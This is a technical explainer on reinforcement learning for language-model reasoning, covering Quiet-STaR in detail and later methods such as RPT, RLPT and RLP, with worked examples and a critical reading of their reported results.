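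Some models even improve when the reward is random. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics on 100 problems with random rewards, and its accuracy rose. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the model already knew. Clay and colleagues explain that the model's most common answers get the most rewards by chance, which helps if those answers are usually right. The same training reduced the GSM8K score of another model, OLMo 3, from 86% to about 32%.

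Reflection can also appear too fast for the model to have learned it from scratch. Tan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only to make its wrong solutions less probable, and left the question out when they calculated the update. After 20 steps, the model wrote 6.5 times as many reflective passages as before, although no step had rewarded it for reflecting.

### Can longer or better training reach further?

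In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) responded to Yue and colleagues, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model then solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But DeepSeek had distilled the starting model from R1, so the training built on reasoning patterns learned from a stronger model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, which would fit the theoretical results on easy examples.

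This question is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what was in their training text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on traces that listed possible continuations, and applied GRPO to puzzles with known solutions. The reward was 1 only if every move was right. Since a position has a limited number of legal moves, they could see how the training changed the probability of each one.

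On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These two effects partly cancel out, which helps to explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 barely changed in the larger models.

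Shen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen. They tested the simplest form of sharpening, in which training raises every probability to the same power and rescales, and found that it fitted only moderately well. However, a move with a probability of 4% has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, so repeated sampling could easily have produced many of these "nearly absent" moves. They also made the comparison with the fine-tuned model, which had already been trained on traces.

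The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same two patterns held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it will produce the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more likely to take correct steps it could already take, but a proof that was practically out of reach is now within reach. This would look like a new ability under pass@256, which allows 256 attempts per problem. With ten million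 attempts, the base model would probably produce the proof too.

A reward given only at the end can fail to start this process, because the model may never produce a first complete success. Clay and colleagues tested this with a single AIME problem, which Qwen 2.5 7B solved 3.9% of the time. Training with a 0-or-1 reward raised the success rate to 10.2%. They then gave partial credit for reaching any of five milestones in the known solution, as judged by another language model, and the rate rose to 92.2%. Some successful solutions combined the steps differently from the reference solution.

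Clay and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model. The test is narrow because they trained and tested on the same problem, and someone had to know the solution to choose the milestones. The partial credit therefore restored some of the supervision that worked traces provide. In another version of the model, they had first suppressed the correct answer until it never appeared. With partial credit, that model relearned some of the intermediate steps but never reached the answer.

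## How does Quiet-STaR learn thoughts from ordinary text?

Quiet-STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, needs only text, whereas the methods described so far need questions with answers that a program can check. It has a pretrained model write a short thought after every token of a web page, and reinforces the thoughts that make the next few tokens easier to predict. In *[PAPERS] Quiet-STaR*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one of the inventors explained that this reward should make the thoughts less tied to one domain than STaR's reward for answering specific questions does.

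### The objective

For a text $x$ cut at position $t$, the model writes a thought $r$ from the part before the cut. Training tries to make the part after the cut as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})}\big[\log p_\theta(x_{\ge t} \mid x_{<t}, r)\big].$$

If the web page about the cafeteria is cut just before the cook's count of 9, the model might give the 9 a probability of 0.1, or a log-probability of −2.3, without generating a thought. If it first writes the thought "23 − 20 + 6 = 9", the probability might rise to 0.9 and the log-probability to −0.1.

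Like a rationale, the thought is a hidden variable. The formula averages the log-probability of the true text over thoughts, so a single thought that gives this text a probability near zero greatly lowers the average, even if the model's other thoughts at that position are good.

### Think: a thought after every token

Quiet-STaR generates a thought after each token of a passage, and each forward pass adds one token to every thought. For a passage of 256 tokens and thoughts of 12 tokens, this takes about a dozen sequential passes. Generating the thoughts one at a time would take 3,072.

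Quiet-STaR can generate thoughts after every token in parallel because a forward pass over a text predicts the next token at every position, not only at the end. In the paper's example, the text is "the cat sat", preceded by a token marking the beginning. Sampling one token after each of these four might give "yes", "orange", "saw" and "down". Each reasonably continues the text before it, but "yes orange saw down" isn't a sentence, so the model can't continue the thoughts by treating these words as a single text.

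The solution is an attention mask, a table that controls which tokens each position can use. A thought token can attend to the text before its thought, the earlier tokens of that thought, and itself. The thought that starts with "saw" can use "the" and "cat", but not "sat", which is the word it is supposed to help predict, or "orange", which belongs to a different thought. With this mask, each further pass adds one token to every thought.

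The mask also reduces computation. Each new thought token attends to only one token from each earlier round, the one in its own thought. With 256 thoughts, a program can make 256 comparisons per earlier round instead of the 65,536 that ordinary attention would make.

The drawback is that thoughts can't build on one another. Each line in a scratchpad can use the lines before it, but each thought in Quiet-STaR starts from the text alone, without the earlier thoughts. A calculation therefore has to fit into a single thought, and the model has to redo it to use the result again two tokens later.

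Two special tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. The model has to learn an embedding for each, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. Zelikman and colleagues initialised both with the embedding of the em dash, because writers often use a dash for a pause or an aside. They also multiplied the gradients for these two embeddings by 100 so that they would change faster. The program inserts both markers itself, and each thought runs for a fixed number of tokens, even if that cuts it off mid-sentence.

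### Talk: mixing two predictions

Because thoughts make the model's predictions worse at first, Zelikman and colleagues added a mixing head, a network of three layers that reads the model's internal state at the end of the thought and its state at the original text token. From these it calculates a weight $w$ for combining the predictions made with and without the thought:

$$\log p^{\text{talk}} = w \log p^{\text{base}} + (1 - w) \log p^{\text{thought}}.$$

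The loss function then rescales the result so that the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1. In the cafeteria example, the log-probability of 9 is −2.3 without the thought and −0.1 with it. With $w = 0.9$, the mixture is about −2.1, only slightly better than without the thought. With $w = 0.5$, it is −1.2. Training can lower $w$ where thoughts help and keep it high elsewhere.

### Learn: comparing thoughts at the same position

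At each position the model writes $K$ thoughts, and each gets a score, the log-likelihood of the next $m$ true tokens under the mixed prediction. Its reward is the difference between its score and the average for that position:

$$s_k = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p^{\text{talk}}(x_{t+i} \mid x_{<t+i}, r_k), \qquad R_k = s_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} s_l.$$

If the model writes two thoughts and they score −5.0 and −6.0, the mean is −5.5 and the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. The true text is $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times as probable after the first thought as after the second. Zelikman and colleagues then set negative rewards to zero, so the gradient for this position is

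$$-\sum_k \max(R_k, 0)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r_k \mid x_{<t}) = -0.5\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r_1 \mid x_{<t}).$$

Every token of the first thought becomes more probable. The second thought contributes nothing.

The paper's notation leaves it slightly unclear whether the average is over log-likelihoods or probabilities. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the mean log-likelihood, and *Quiet-Star-Custom / modeling_quiet.py*, a modified copy of the code, calculates it that way. Averaging the probabilities first would give a baseline of −5.38 and rewards of +0.38 and −0.62, so the same thought would still get the higher reward.

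Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, and acknowledged that this may introduce some bias. For example, suppose three thoughts are equally likely at some position and score −5, −5.5 and −6, and the model draws two at a time. With the full reward, the best thought gains probability on average, the worst loses the same amount and the middle one stays the same. Without the negative rewards, the middle thought loses a little too, because what it gains when drawn with the worst thought doesn't make up for what it loses whenever the best one is reinforced. Dropping the negative rewards therefore favours the best thought and distinguishes less sharply between mediocre and bad ones.

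The reward also doesn't depend on whether thinking improved the prediction. If the model would have scored −4.5 without a thought, both thoughts in the first example made the prediction worse, yet the optimiser still reinforces the one that scored −5.0. A second loss term, the negative log-likelihood of the true tokens under the mixed prediction, limits the harm from such thoughts by pushing $w$ towards the prediction without the thought wherever that one is better. This term also trains the model to use the thoughts that the policy gradient trains it to write.

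### Why several future tokens count

Suppose the text is "the cook then counted exactly 9". After "counted", the model writes a thought that works out the 9. The next token is "exactly", which the thought doesn't help predict. If the score covered only that token, a correct calculation would score no higher than nonsense. A score that covers four tokens includes the 9, so the thought gets credit for helping to predict it.

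To score the 9, the model must have a word in the position of "exactly". If it generated that word itself, it might produce "only", and it would then have to predict the rest of the original sentence after a word that isn't in it. Training on many such cases would teach the model to partly disregard the text before each token. Zelikman and colleagues instead used teacher forcing, feeding in "exactly" as if the model had generated it.

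### What it costs

With two thoughts of 12 tokens at each of 256 positions, the model writes

$$256 \times 2 \times 12 = 6{,}144$$

thought tokens for one short passage, or 24 for every token of real text. Each update uses eight passages, which makes 49,152. Zelikman and colleagues trained every model on a single machine with eight H100 processors. *quiet star*, an independent implementation for a much smaller Qwen model with half a billion parameters, takes a little over a second per passage on a consumer graphics card.

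This extra computation continues after training, because the model generates a thought before every token it writes. *quietstar 8 ahead*, the version Zelikman released, generates eight thought tokens for each output token. Huang and colleagues measured how long it takes to continue a 256-token prompt by 128 tokens. Plain Mistral took 3.2 seconds, while Quiet-STaR took 33.0 seconds with eight thought tokens per output token and 52.7 seconds with 16.

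Zelikman and colleagues see a benefit in this overhead, because there is otherwise no general way to use more computation to predict the next token better. However, Quiet-STaR applies the extra computation to easy and hard tokens alike.

### Results on Mistral 7B

The experiments used Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. Zelikman and colleagues continued its pretraining on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical and technical web pages that they expected to contain many tokens that thoughts would help predict. They also tried C4, a more general collection of web text. They then tested the model on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA without training it on either or giving it worked examples in the prompt. The model had to answer directly, using only its hidden thoughts for intermediate reasoning.

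| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |
| Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |

Scores on both tests rose with the length of the thoughts used in training. The gains carried over to word problems and common-sense questions even though the training didn't target either kind.

Training on more mathematical text could have improved the model on its own. To check this, Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral on the same text without thoughts, and they report that the model trained with thoughts predicted difficult tokens better than this control. But the control used far less computation, both in training and when answering. A control with equally long but empty thoughts would have shown how much of the gain came from the words and how much from the extra computation. The paper's closest comparison is with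 another group's pause tokens, which are learned tokens without content, and these gave much smaller gains.

The scores themselves need some care. Zelikman and colleagues describe calculating the probability of the correct answer, given that the model produces one of the possible answers. Huang and colleagues, who adopted the same evaluation, write this as a formula, which for a one-token answer comes to

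$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{correct option})}{\sum_{\text{options}} p(\text{option})}.$$

A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and the four others 0.15 each scores 40% on that question, even though it would always get the question right by choosing the most probable option. If the 2024 figures come from the same formula, part of the rise on CommonsenseQA could come from higher probabilities on correct answers that the model already ranked first. The 47.2% would also not be comparable with the 72.5% that GPT-J reached with STaR. A separate problem with that comparison is that GPT-J had trained on CommonsenseQA questions.

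### Thinking while reasoning aloud

A model can also generate a silent thought before each token of an ordinary chain of thought. Zelikman and colleagues tested this with eight-token thoughts and the prompt "Let's think step by step". They sampled eight chains per problem and took the most common answer. Adding the silent thoughts raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.6% to 47.7%.

These percentages come from only 128 problems, however, so they represent 52 and 61 correct answers. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ problems is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4.3 points for the first score and 4.4 for the second. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 6.2 points, and a 95% interval around the 7.0-point gain would run from about −5 to +19 points.

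If both models answered the same 128 problems, the real uncertainty may be smaller, depending on how many answers the thoughts fixed and how many they spoiled, which the paper does not report. If they fixed nine and spoiled none, luck would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.4% of the time. If they fixed 20 and spoiled 11, luck would produce one about 15% of the time.

The paper also shows five solutions by each of three models to one GSM8K problem, in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven and she sells the rest for $2 each. The original Mistral and the control trained on OpenWebMath without thoughts each reached the right answer, $18, in one of five attempts. The Quiet-STaR model reached it in four, with plainer solutions that set out one small fact per line. In the failed attempt, it worked out which subtraction it needed and then repeated that line until the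 text ended. One problem is little evidence, but it illustrates what Zelikman and colleagues mean when they call the model's reasoning chains more structured.

Visible reasoning still worked much better than Quiet-STaR's thoughts alone. Mistral scored 40.6% with eight ordinary chains and no thoughts, nearly four times the 10.9% that Quiet-STaR reached without a chain, though the two figures were scored differently. Visible reasoning probably did better because the steps of a chain can build on one another.

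### Which parts mattered

Zelikman and colleagues tested some of their choices on a version with 12-token thoughts and four future tokens.

| Change | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several thoughts, instead of one thought with none | about +0.5 points | about +3 points |
| Scoring more than one future token | +0.3 points | +3.1 points |

Using three or four thoughts per position instead of two added only another 0.1 to 0.3 points. Scoring more than two future tokens didn't improve accuracy further, although the thoughts then seemed more coherent to the researchers. Most of the benefit therefore came from the basic idea, and the refinements made more difference to common sense than to arithmetic.

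The simpler reward in the first row, which measures how much one thought improves prediction over no thought, performed worse but still did well. It also avoids reinforcing a thought that hurts prediction just because another thought hurts it more. *RLP* (2025) later based its reward on this kind of comparison.

### Getting worse again

In several training runs, scores on the two tests rose and then fell. Zelikman and colleagues suspect this is because the model wasn't trained on the tests, so the role of its thoughts could change over time. A thought that helps predict the next four tokens of a web page may not help solve a word problem.

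Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own Quiet-STaR run on Mistral, where accuracy on GSM8K peaked at around step 100 of 150. At eight passages of 256 tokens per step, the model had trained on 204,800 tokens by then, roughly the length of a long novel and too little text to teach it much mathematics. It seems more likely that Mistral learned a new way to use what it already knew, and then began to lose that habit.

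The decline also makes the method harder to use, because the training loss doesn't show when to stop and someone has to watch a benchmark instead. If they report their result on the same benchmark, the best score from the training run will slightly overstate the model's performance.

### Most tokens gain almost nothing

When Zelikman and colleagues compared predictions with and without thoughts across ordinary text, the average improvement was small. Most tokens were unaffected, but a small fraction of hard ones became much more probable. This is to be expected, because a good model already assigns a high probability to "ing" after "the person is run-", so a thought can add little.

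An average over all tokens can hide large gains on a few of them. If ten tokens in a passage of 256 each gain 0.5 in log-probability and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is about 0.02. In a mathematical discussion that the researchers examined, the thoughts seemed to help most where the writer had to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. This fits the account by Prystawski and colleagues, in which intermediate tokens connect facts that seldom appear together in the training text. The thoughts made some other tokens in the same passage harder to predict.

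The imbalance makes learning inefficient as well as compute-intensive. At a position where no thought can help, the two thoughts still get slightly different scores, and the optimiser reinforces whichever scored higher. Most of the 6,144 thought tokens in a passage are generated at such positions. That may be one reason why C4, with its more general text, produced smaller gains than OpenWebMath.

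### What the thoughts look like

In one published example, a web page explains how to make magnesium nitride. After the words "can be", the model generates a thought that begins the chemical equation, with magnesium on the left. The page continues with "formed by heating the metal", which is easier to predict when the thought already includes the metal used in the reaction.

Other useful thoughts look less like reasoning. One example comes from a page about proving that two sets are equal, which states that the first half of the proof tends to be the trickiest for students. Before "trickiest", the model generated the thought that this half tends to be "the more difficult". The thought is a rough guess at the rest of the sentence, and it helps because the actual text has nearly the same meaning.

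Zelikman and colleagues chose both examples because the thoughts had helped. Huang and colleagues give a less favourable example from their eight-token version. In the problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, so the answer is 3. Just before the answer, where a thought should have been most useful, the model wrote the beginning of a new question. A reader in the forum thread asked for a full page of output with every thought left in, which would show what is typical better than a few selected cases.

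### Why the training is fragile

How much a thought helps depends on how the model uses it, and the model learns to use thoughts from the ones it has written so far. Early in training, it both writes and uses them poorly. Even a thought that contains the correct next word receives no reward if the mixing head gives it no weight, because the mixed prediction stays the same.

Removing the mixing head, so that the model has to predict from the state after the thought, did not solve this. When Zelikman and colleagues tried it, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its scores on other tasks did not improve. This may be because the thoughts are a distraction at first, and the fastest way to reduce the loss is to attend only to the original text. Once the model does that, every thought at a position gets the same score, so every reward is zero and the model has no signal for learning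 to write better thoughts.

They also tried to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. The Gumbel-Softmax trick replaces the choice of one definite token with a blend of all tokens, where token $i$ has the weight

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the blend approaches a single token, which is token $i$ with probability $p_i$. Unlike a choice of a single token, the blend changes smoothly with the network's weights, so a gradient can pass through it. Zelikman and colleagues used a version in which the model reads a single token and the blend is used only to calculate the gradient.

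With many such steps in a row, the gradients vanished, because they had to pass back from the predicted text through every token of the thought and could shrink at each one. If each step halved the gradient, only about 0.02% of it would be left after 12 tokens.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried methods such as PPO, but early results were unpromising because the reward that PPO's extra network has to predict keeps changing as the mixing head learns. When they used separate output layers for thinking and for predicting text, training was too unstable for the model to learn anything. In general, training became less stable as they put more components between the model's output and the final prediction. They arrived at Quiet-STaR's design largely by removing every component they could.

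### Training it again on two models

To have something to compare their own method with, which shortens the thoughts in stages, Huang and colleagues first trained ordinary Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath. They used Mistral 7B again and a newer model, Qwen2.5 7B:

| Thought tokens / future tokens scored | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5, GSM8K | Qwen2.5, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
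| No training | 4.9% | 35.4% | 11.6% | 52.4% |
| 8 / 4 | 7.2% | 39.3% | 11.9% | 54.9% |
| 12 / 4 | 8.4% | 43.4% | 17.1% | 59.7% |
| 16 / 8 | 9.8% | 45.3% | 17.7% | 66.5% |

The Mistral results are close to the originals, and the method also worked on a second model, Qwen2.5. Longer thoughts again went with higher scores, although the last row differs in the number of future tokens as well as in thought length. With eight thought tokens, Qwen2.5 barely improved on GSM8K.

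This is good evidence that other people can reproduce the effect. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because Huang and colleagues compared Quiet-STaR only with the same models before training, not with models trained on the same pages without thoughts. Their result on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about the physical world, also raises doubts about the scoring. PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing gives 50%. Mistral scored 45.9% before training and 54.7% with 16-token thoughts. A score below chance suggests that this way of scoring doesn't capture much of what the model knows, and that some of the improvement may come from handling the question format better.

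### Does the model need its thoughts?

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, object that methods like STaR and Quiet-STaR let the model read the full original text when it makes its prediction, so it doesn't have to rely on the reasoning it has written. The failed experiment without a mixing head is an extreme case of the same problem.

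Their remedy is to delete the question once the reasoning is complete, so the model must answer from the reasoning alone. They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, rewarding it according to how probable the reasoning made the correct answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that could still read the question. When they damaged the written reasoning, for instance by deleting parts of it, the probability of the correct text generally fell more in the models that had only the reasoning to work from.

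Quiet-STaR could not adopt this remedy unchanged, since a 12-token thought can't replace a whole page. But the damage test would be easy to adapt by swapping thoughts between positions and checking whether the gains disappear. Zelikman and colleagues did not report such a test, so their results don't show how much of the improvement depends on what the thoughts contain.

### What one model leaves open

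Zelikman and colleagues applied Quiet-STaR to only one model. They expected larger gains from better models, since reasoning had often helped stronger models more. One set of experiments provides some support for this. Qwen2.5 with 16-token thoughts gained 14.1 points on CommonsenseQA, while Mistral gained 9.9.

The model also generates every thought, whether or not it is useful. The mixing head can disregard a useless thought, but only after the model has spent compute generating it. Zelikman and colleagues suggest predicting in advance whether a thought will be useful and skipping it if not. They expect this to be harder, because a thought is easier to judge once it exists. The modified copy of their code includes such a predictor, with a threshold, but still generates every thought.

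Quiet-STaR does not test training from scratch. A model trained with thoughts from the start would not have to adapt to them later, which might make the mixing head unnecessary. But an untrained model's first thoughts would be random tokens, so the differences between their rewards would be almost entirely noise.

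## Does rewarding better text prediction work at larger scale?

Quiet-STaR had a 7-billion-parameter model write a thought of about a dozen tokens at every position in a text. In 2025, three research groups instead had their models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before each prediction, and trained them on far fewer predictions.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, call their method reinforcement pre-training (RPT). *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RLPT, a method from Tencent. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues) describes Nvidia's method of the same name. All three methods sample several thoughts at the same point in a text and use a form of GRPO to reinforce the better ones. They differ in what counts as a good prediction and in which models they start from.

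| | RPT | RLPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The next token | The next sentence | The next token |
| Reward | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 1 if a judge model finds the same meaning, otherwise 0 | Rise in the log-probability of the true token |
| Starting model | A 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason | Base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, first fine-tuned to follow instructions | Base models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters |
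| Thoughts per prediction | 8, up to about 8,000 tokens each | 8, up to about 8,000 tokens each | 16, up to 2,048 tokens each |

### Exact words, same meaning or higher probability

In RPT, the model reasons about how a text will continue and then writes its guess in a box. The guess earns a reward only if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops where a token ends. One published example is a page about the length of vectors that breaks off after "we can go over some". The model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", and must pick the word the page used.

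To avoid tokens that need no thought, Dong and colleagues trained only on positions where a small model's predictions had high entropy, meaning the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

RLPT doesn't require the prediction to match the original wording. The model predicts a whole sentence, and a second language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation. In one of the two training tasks, the model sees only the text before the missing sentence, and in the other it also sees the sentence after it. Li and colleagues first required the prediction to match a single sentence. This worked badly because sentences contain very different amounts of information. One may contain a single formula and the next the whole solution to a subproblem, so the model often predicted several sentences at once and got no reward.

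RLP doesn't ask the model to name the next token at all. It measures how much a thought $c$ raises the probability of the true token $x_t$:

$$r(c) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{\bar p_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The top of the fraction is the probability the model gives the token with the thought, and the bottom is the probability a copy of the model gives the same token without one. Suppose the cafeteria page stops just before the 9, and the copy gives the 9 a probability of 0.1. A thought that raises this to 0.6 gets a reward of log 6, or +1.79. A confused thought that lowers it to 0.05 gets log 0.5, or −0.69.

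This is called an information-gain reward. To see what it optimises, we can average it over the tokens that might really come next, with $p^*$ as their true distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p^*}[r(c)] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[-\log \bar p_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)\big].$$

Each term on the right is an average next-token loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. The average reward is therefore how much the thought reduces that loss.

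### A slow copy that cancels out

The copy in RLP changes slowly. After each training step, its weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the model's new ones:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta.$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain this as a compromise. A frozen copy would fall further behind the model as training went on, so even poor thoughts would look helpful. A copy that always matched the model would push the reward toward zero and, they argue, lead to degenerate strategies. But many of their experiments lasted only 200 steps, after which the original weights still make up 82% of the copy, so the copy was nearly frozen in those runs.

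The copy also matters less than this explanation suggests. For each of the $G$ thoughts at one position, RLP calculates an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward:

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\Big(r(c_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r(c_j)\Big).$$

The copy's log-probability is the same for every thought at that position, so the subtraction removes it. In the cafeteria example, the two thoughts have advantages of +2.48 and −2.48. If the copy had given the 9 a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, both rewards would be 2.30 higher, but the advantages would not change. The copy therefore does not affect training in the algorithm as published. The model learns from comparing thoughts with one another, much as in Quiet-STaR, and training can still reinforce the least harmful of several harmful thoughts.

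Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless tested four speeds for the copy and got average scores from 38.8% to 39.5%. Either their code differs from the published algorithm, or this spread is ordinary variation between runs. If it is ordinary variation, other differences of well under a point in their results mean little.

Unlike Quiet-STaR, RLP makes bad thoughts less probable instead of ignoring them, and it has no ordinary prediction loss. The gradient reaches only the thought tokens, so nothing directly trains the model to use its thoughts, and the method relies on the base model's existing ability to read a piece of reasoning and continue from it.

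### Does prediction itself improve?

Dong and colleagues tested RPT on 200 held-out competition problems with solutions. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. The table shows how often each model got the next token right, at three levels of minimum entropy:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
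| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

The reasoning model probably does so much worse when it reasons first because its later training taught it to solve problems and box the solution. Here it has to work out what another writer will say next and box exactly that. It probably boxed final answers, whole phrases or reasonable synonyms, all of which the exact-match rule rejects. When it predicts directly, it takes the most probable token, which is what pretraining prepared it to do. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two models, which scored 4.8% and 8.5% on easy tokens when they reasoned first and 42.0% and 47.9% when they didn't.

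The 3.31% therefore mostly reflects an unfamiliar task. RPT raised it by 41.8 points, but 38.3 of those only brought the model back to its accuracy without thinking. The net gain is 3.5 points on easy tokens, 4.1 on medium ones and 3.3 on hard ones, which made the model about as accurate as a version with 32 billion parameters. Prediction did improve, but some of the gain may come from seeing more competition mathematics, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same solutions in the ordinary way.

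Tian and colleagues' own method, RMT, supplies part of the missing evidence. It rewards exact matches on selected tokens, as RPT does, and trains on all the other tokens with the ordinary next-token loss. It also moves from easier tokens to harder ones and gradually shortens the thoughts. Here are the averages over the three levels of difficulty:

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
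| Predicting directly, no training | 31.1% | 35.8% |
| RMT without the ordinary loss | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| Full RMT | 46.9% | 59.1% |

RMT did far better than Tian and colleagues' run of RPT, which reached 35.9%. But most of RMT's advantage disappears without the ordinary loss. They did not include a model trained on the same text with only that loss, which would show how much the thoughts contribute.

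The direct evidence for RLP is that average loss on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 1.77 to 1.50 per token, which makes the true token about 1.3 times as probable on average. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the thoughts, but again they compare only with the base model before RLP training.

### A lead that shrinks after post-training

Better prediction is useful here mainly if it makes the model better at solving problems. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with RLP on a billion tokens of general pretraining text and trained a control model on the same text with the ordinary loss. They also took a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP on another 250 million tokens. Its control continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion tokens. They then post-trained all the models in the same way,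 with fine-tuning on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no further pretraining | 30.32% | 39.34% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary pretraining | 30.85% | 39.90% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.03% | 42.51% |
| 12B model, ordinary pretraining | 42.81% | 65.31% |
| 12B model, RLP | 61.32% | 68.09% |

The paper describes these gains as compounding with post-training, but by its own figures the lead shrinks after post-training, from 5.2 points to 2.6 for the small model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for the large one. Some of the lead survives, which matters more, since models are usually post-trained before release.

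The overall score also counts science more heavily than mathematics. It averages three numbers, of which one is for mathematics and two are for the same science and general-knowledge tests, scored once with the model's most probable answer and once with sampled answers. (The mathematics average for the small model seems to divide the sum of five test scores by six. Correcting this raises every overall score by about two points and hardly changes the gaps.)

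This weighting favours RLP. Before post-training, the small model beat its control by only one point in mathematics but by 7.7 points on the science tests. The science lead was large mainly because ordinary training had lowered the control's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 50.1% to 42.0%. RLP instead raised the model's score to 56.1%. So RLP seems to have avoided some damage that ordinary training on this text caused, and also to have produced gains of its own.

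The 12-billion-parameter model got worse on two mathematics tests after RLP. Its score fell slightly on MATH500, from 79.95% to 78.68%, and from 70.63% to 57.19% on AMC23. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the drop is about five problems. After post-training, the RLP model scored higher than the control on AMC23, 75.00% to 62.19%. On science after post-training, RLP was 5.6 points ahead when scored on most probable answers but 2.0 points behind when scored on sampled ones. The overall lead of 2.8 points is not very secure because the results behind it vary this much.

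### How much is learning to take the test?

A base model is trained to continue text, so it may respond to a multiple-choice question by writing another question. A grading program marks that response wrong even if the model could have answered correctly. Training that only taught the model to reason briefly and then state an option could therefore raise its score a lot.

Some of the starting scores are too low to be explained by missing knowledge alone. MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing gives 25%, but Li and colleagues report 4.2% for the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to an early version of their 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and its score went from 11.6% to 13.1%. On the later version, RLP raised MMLU from 54.1% to 78.8%. The model can't have learned the answers to another quarter of the questions from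 250 million tokens of text, with no loss that teaches it facts, so it must have learned most of them before RLP.

RLPT shows how large this effect can be, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models to follow instructions before rewarding any predictions. They needed this step to get the model to attempt the task at all. For Qwen3-4B, the two stages contributed as follows:

| | Base model | After instruction fine-tuning | After RLPT |
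|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.6% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 17.7% | 31.3% | 39.4% |
| KOR-Bench (unfamiliar rules) | 3.7% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.3% | 20.6% | 27.2% |

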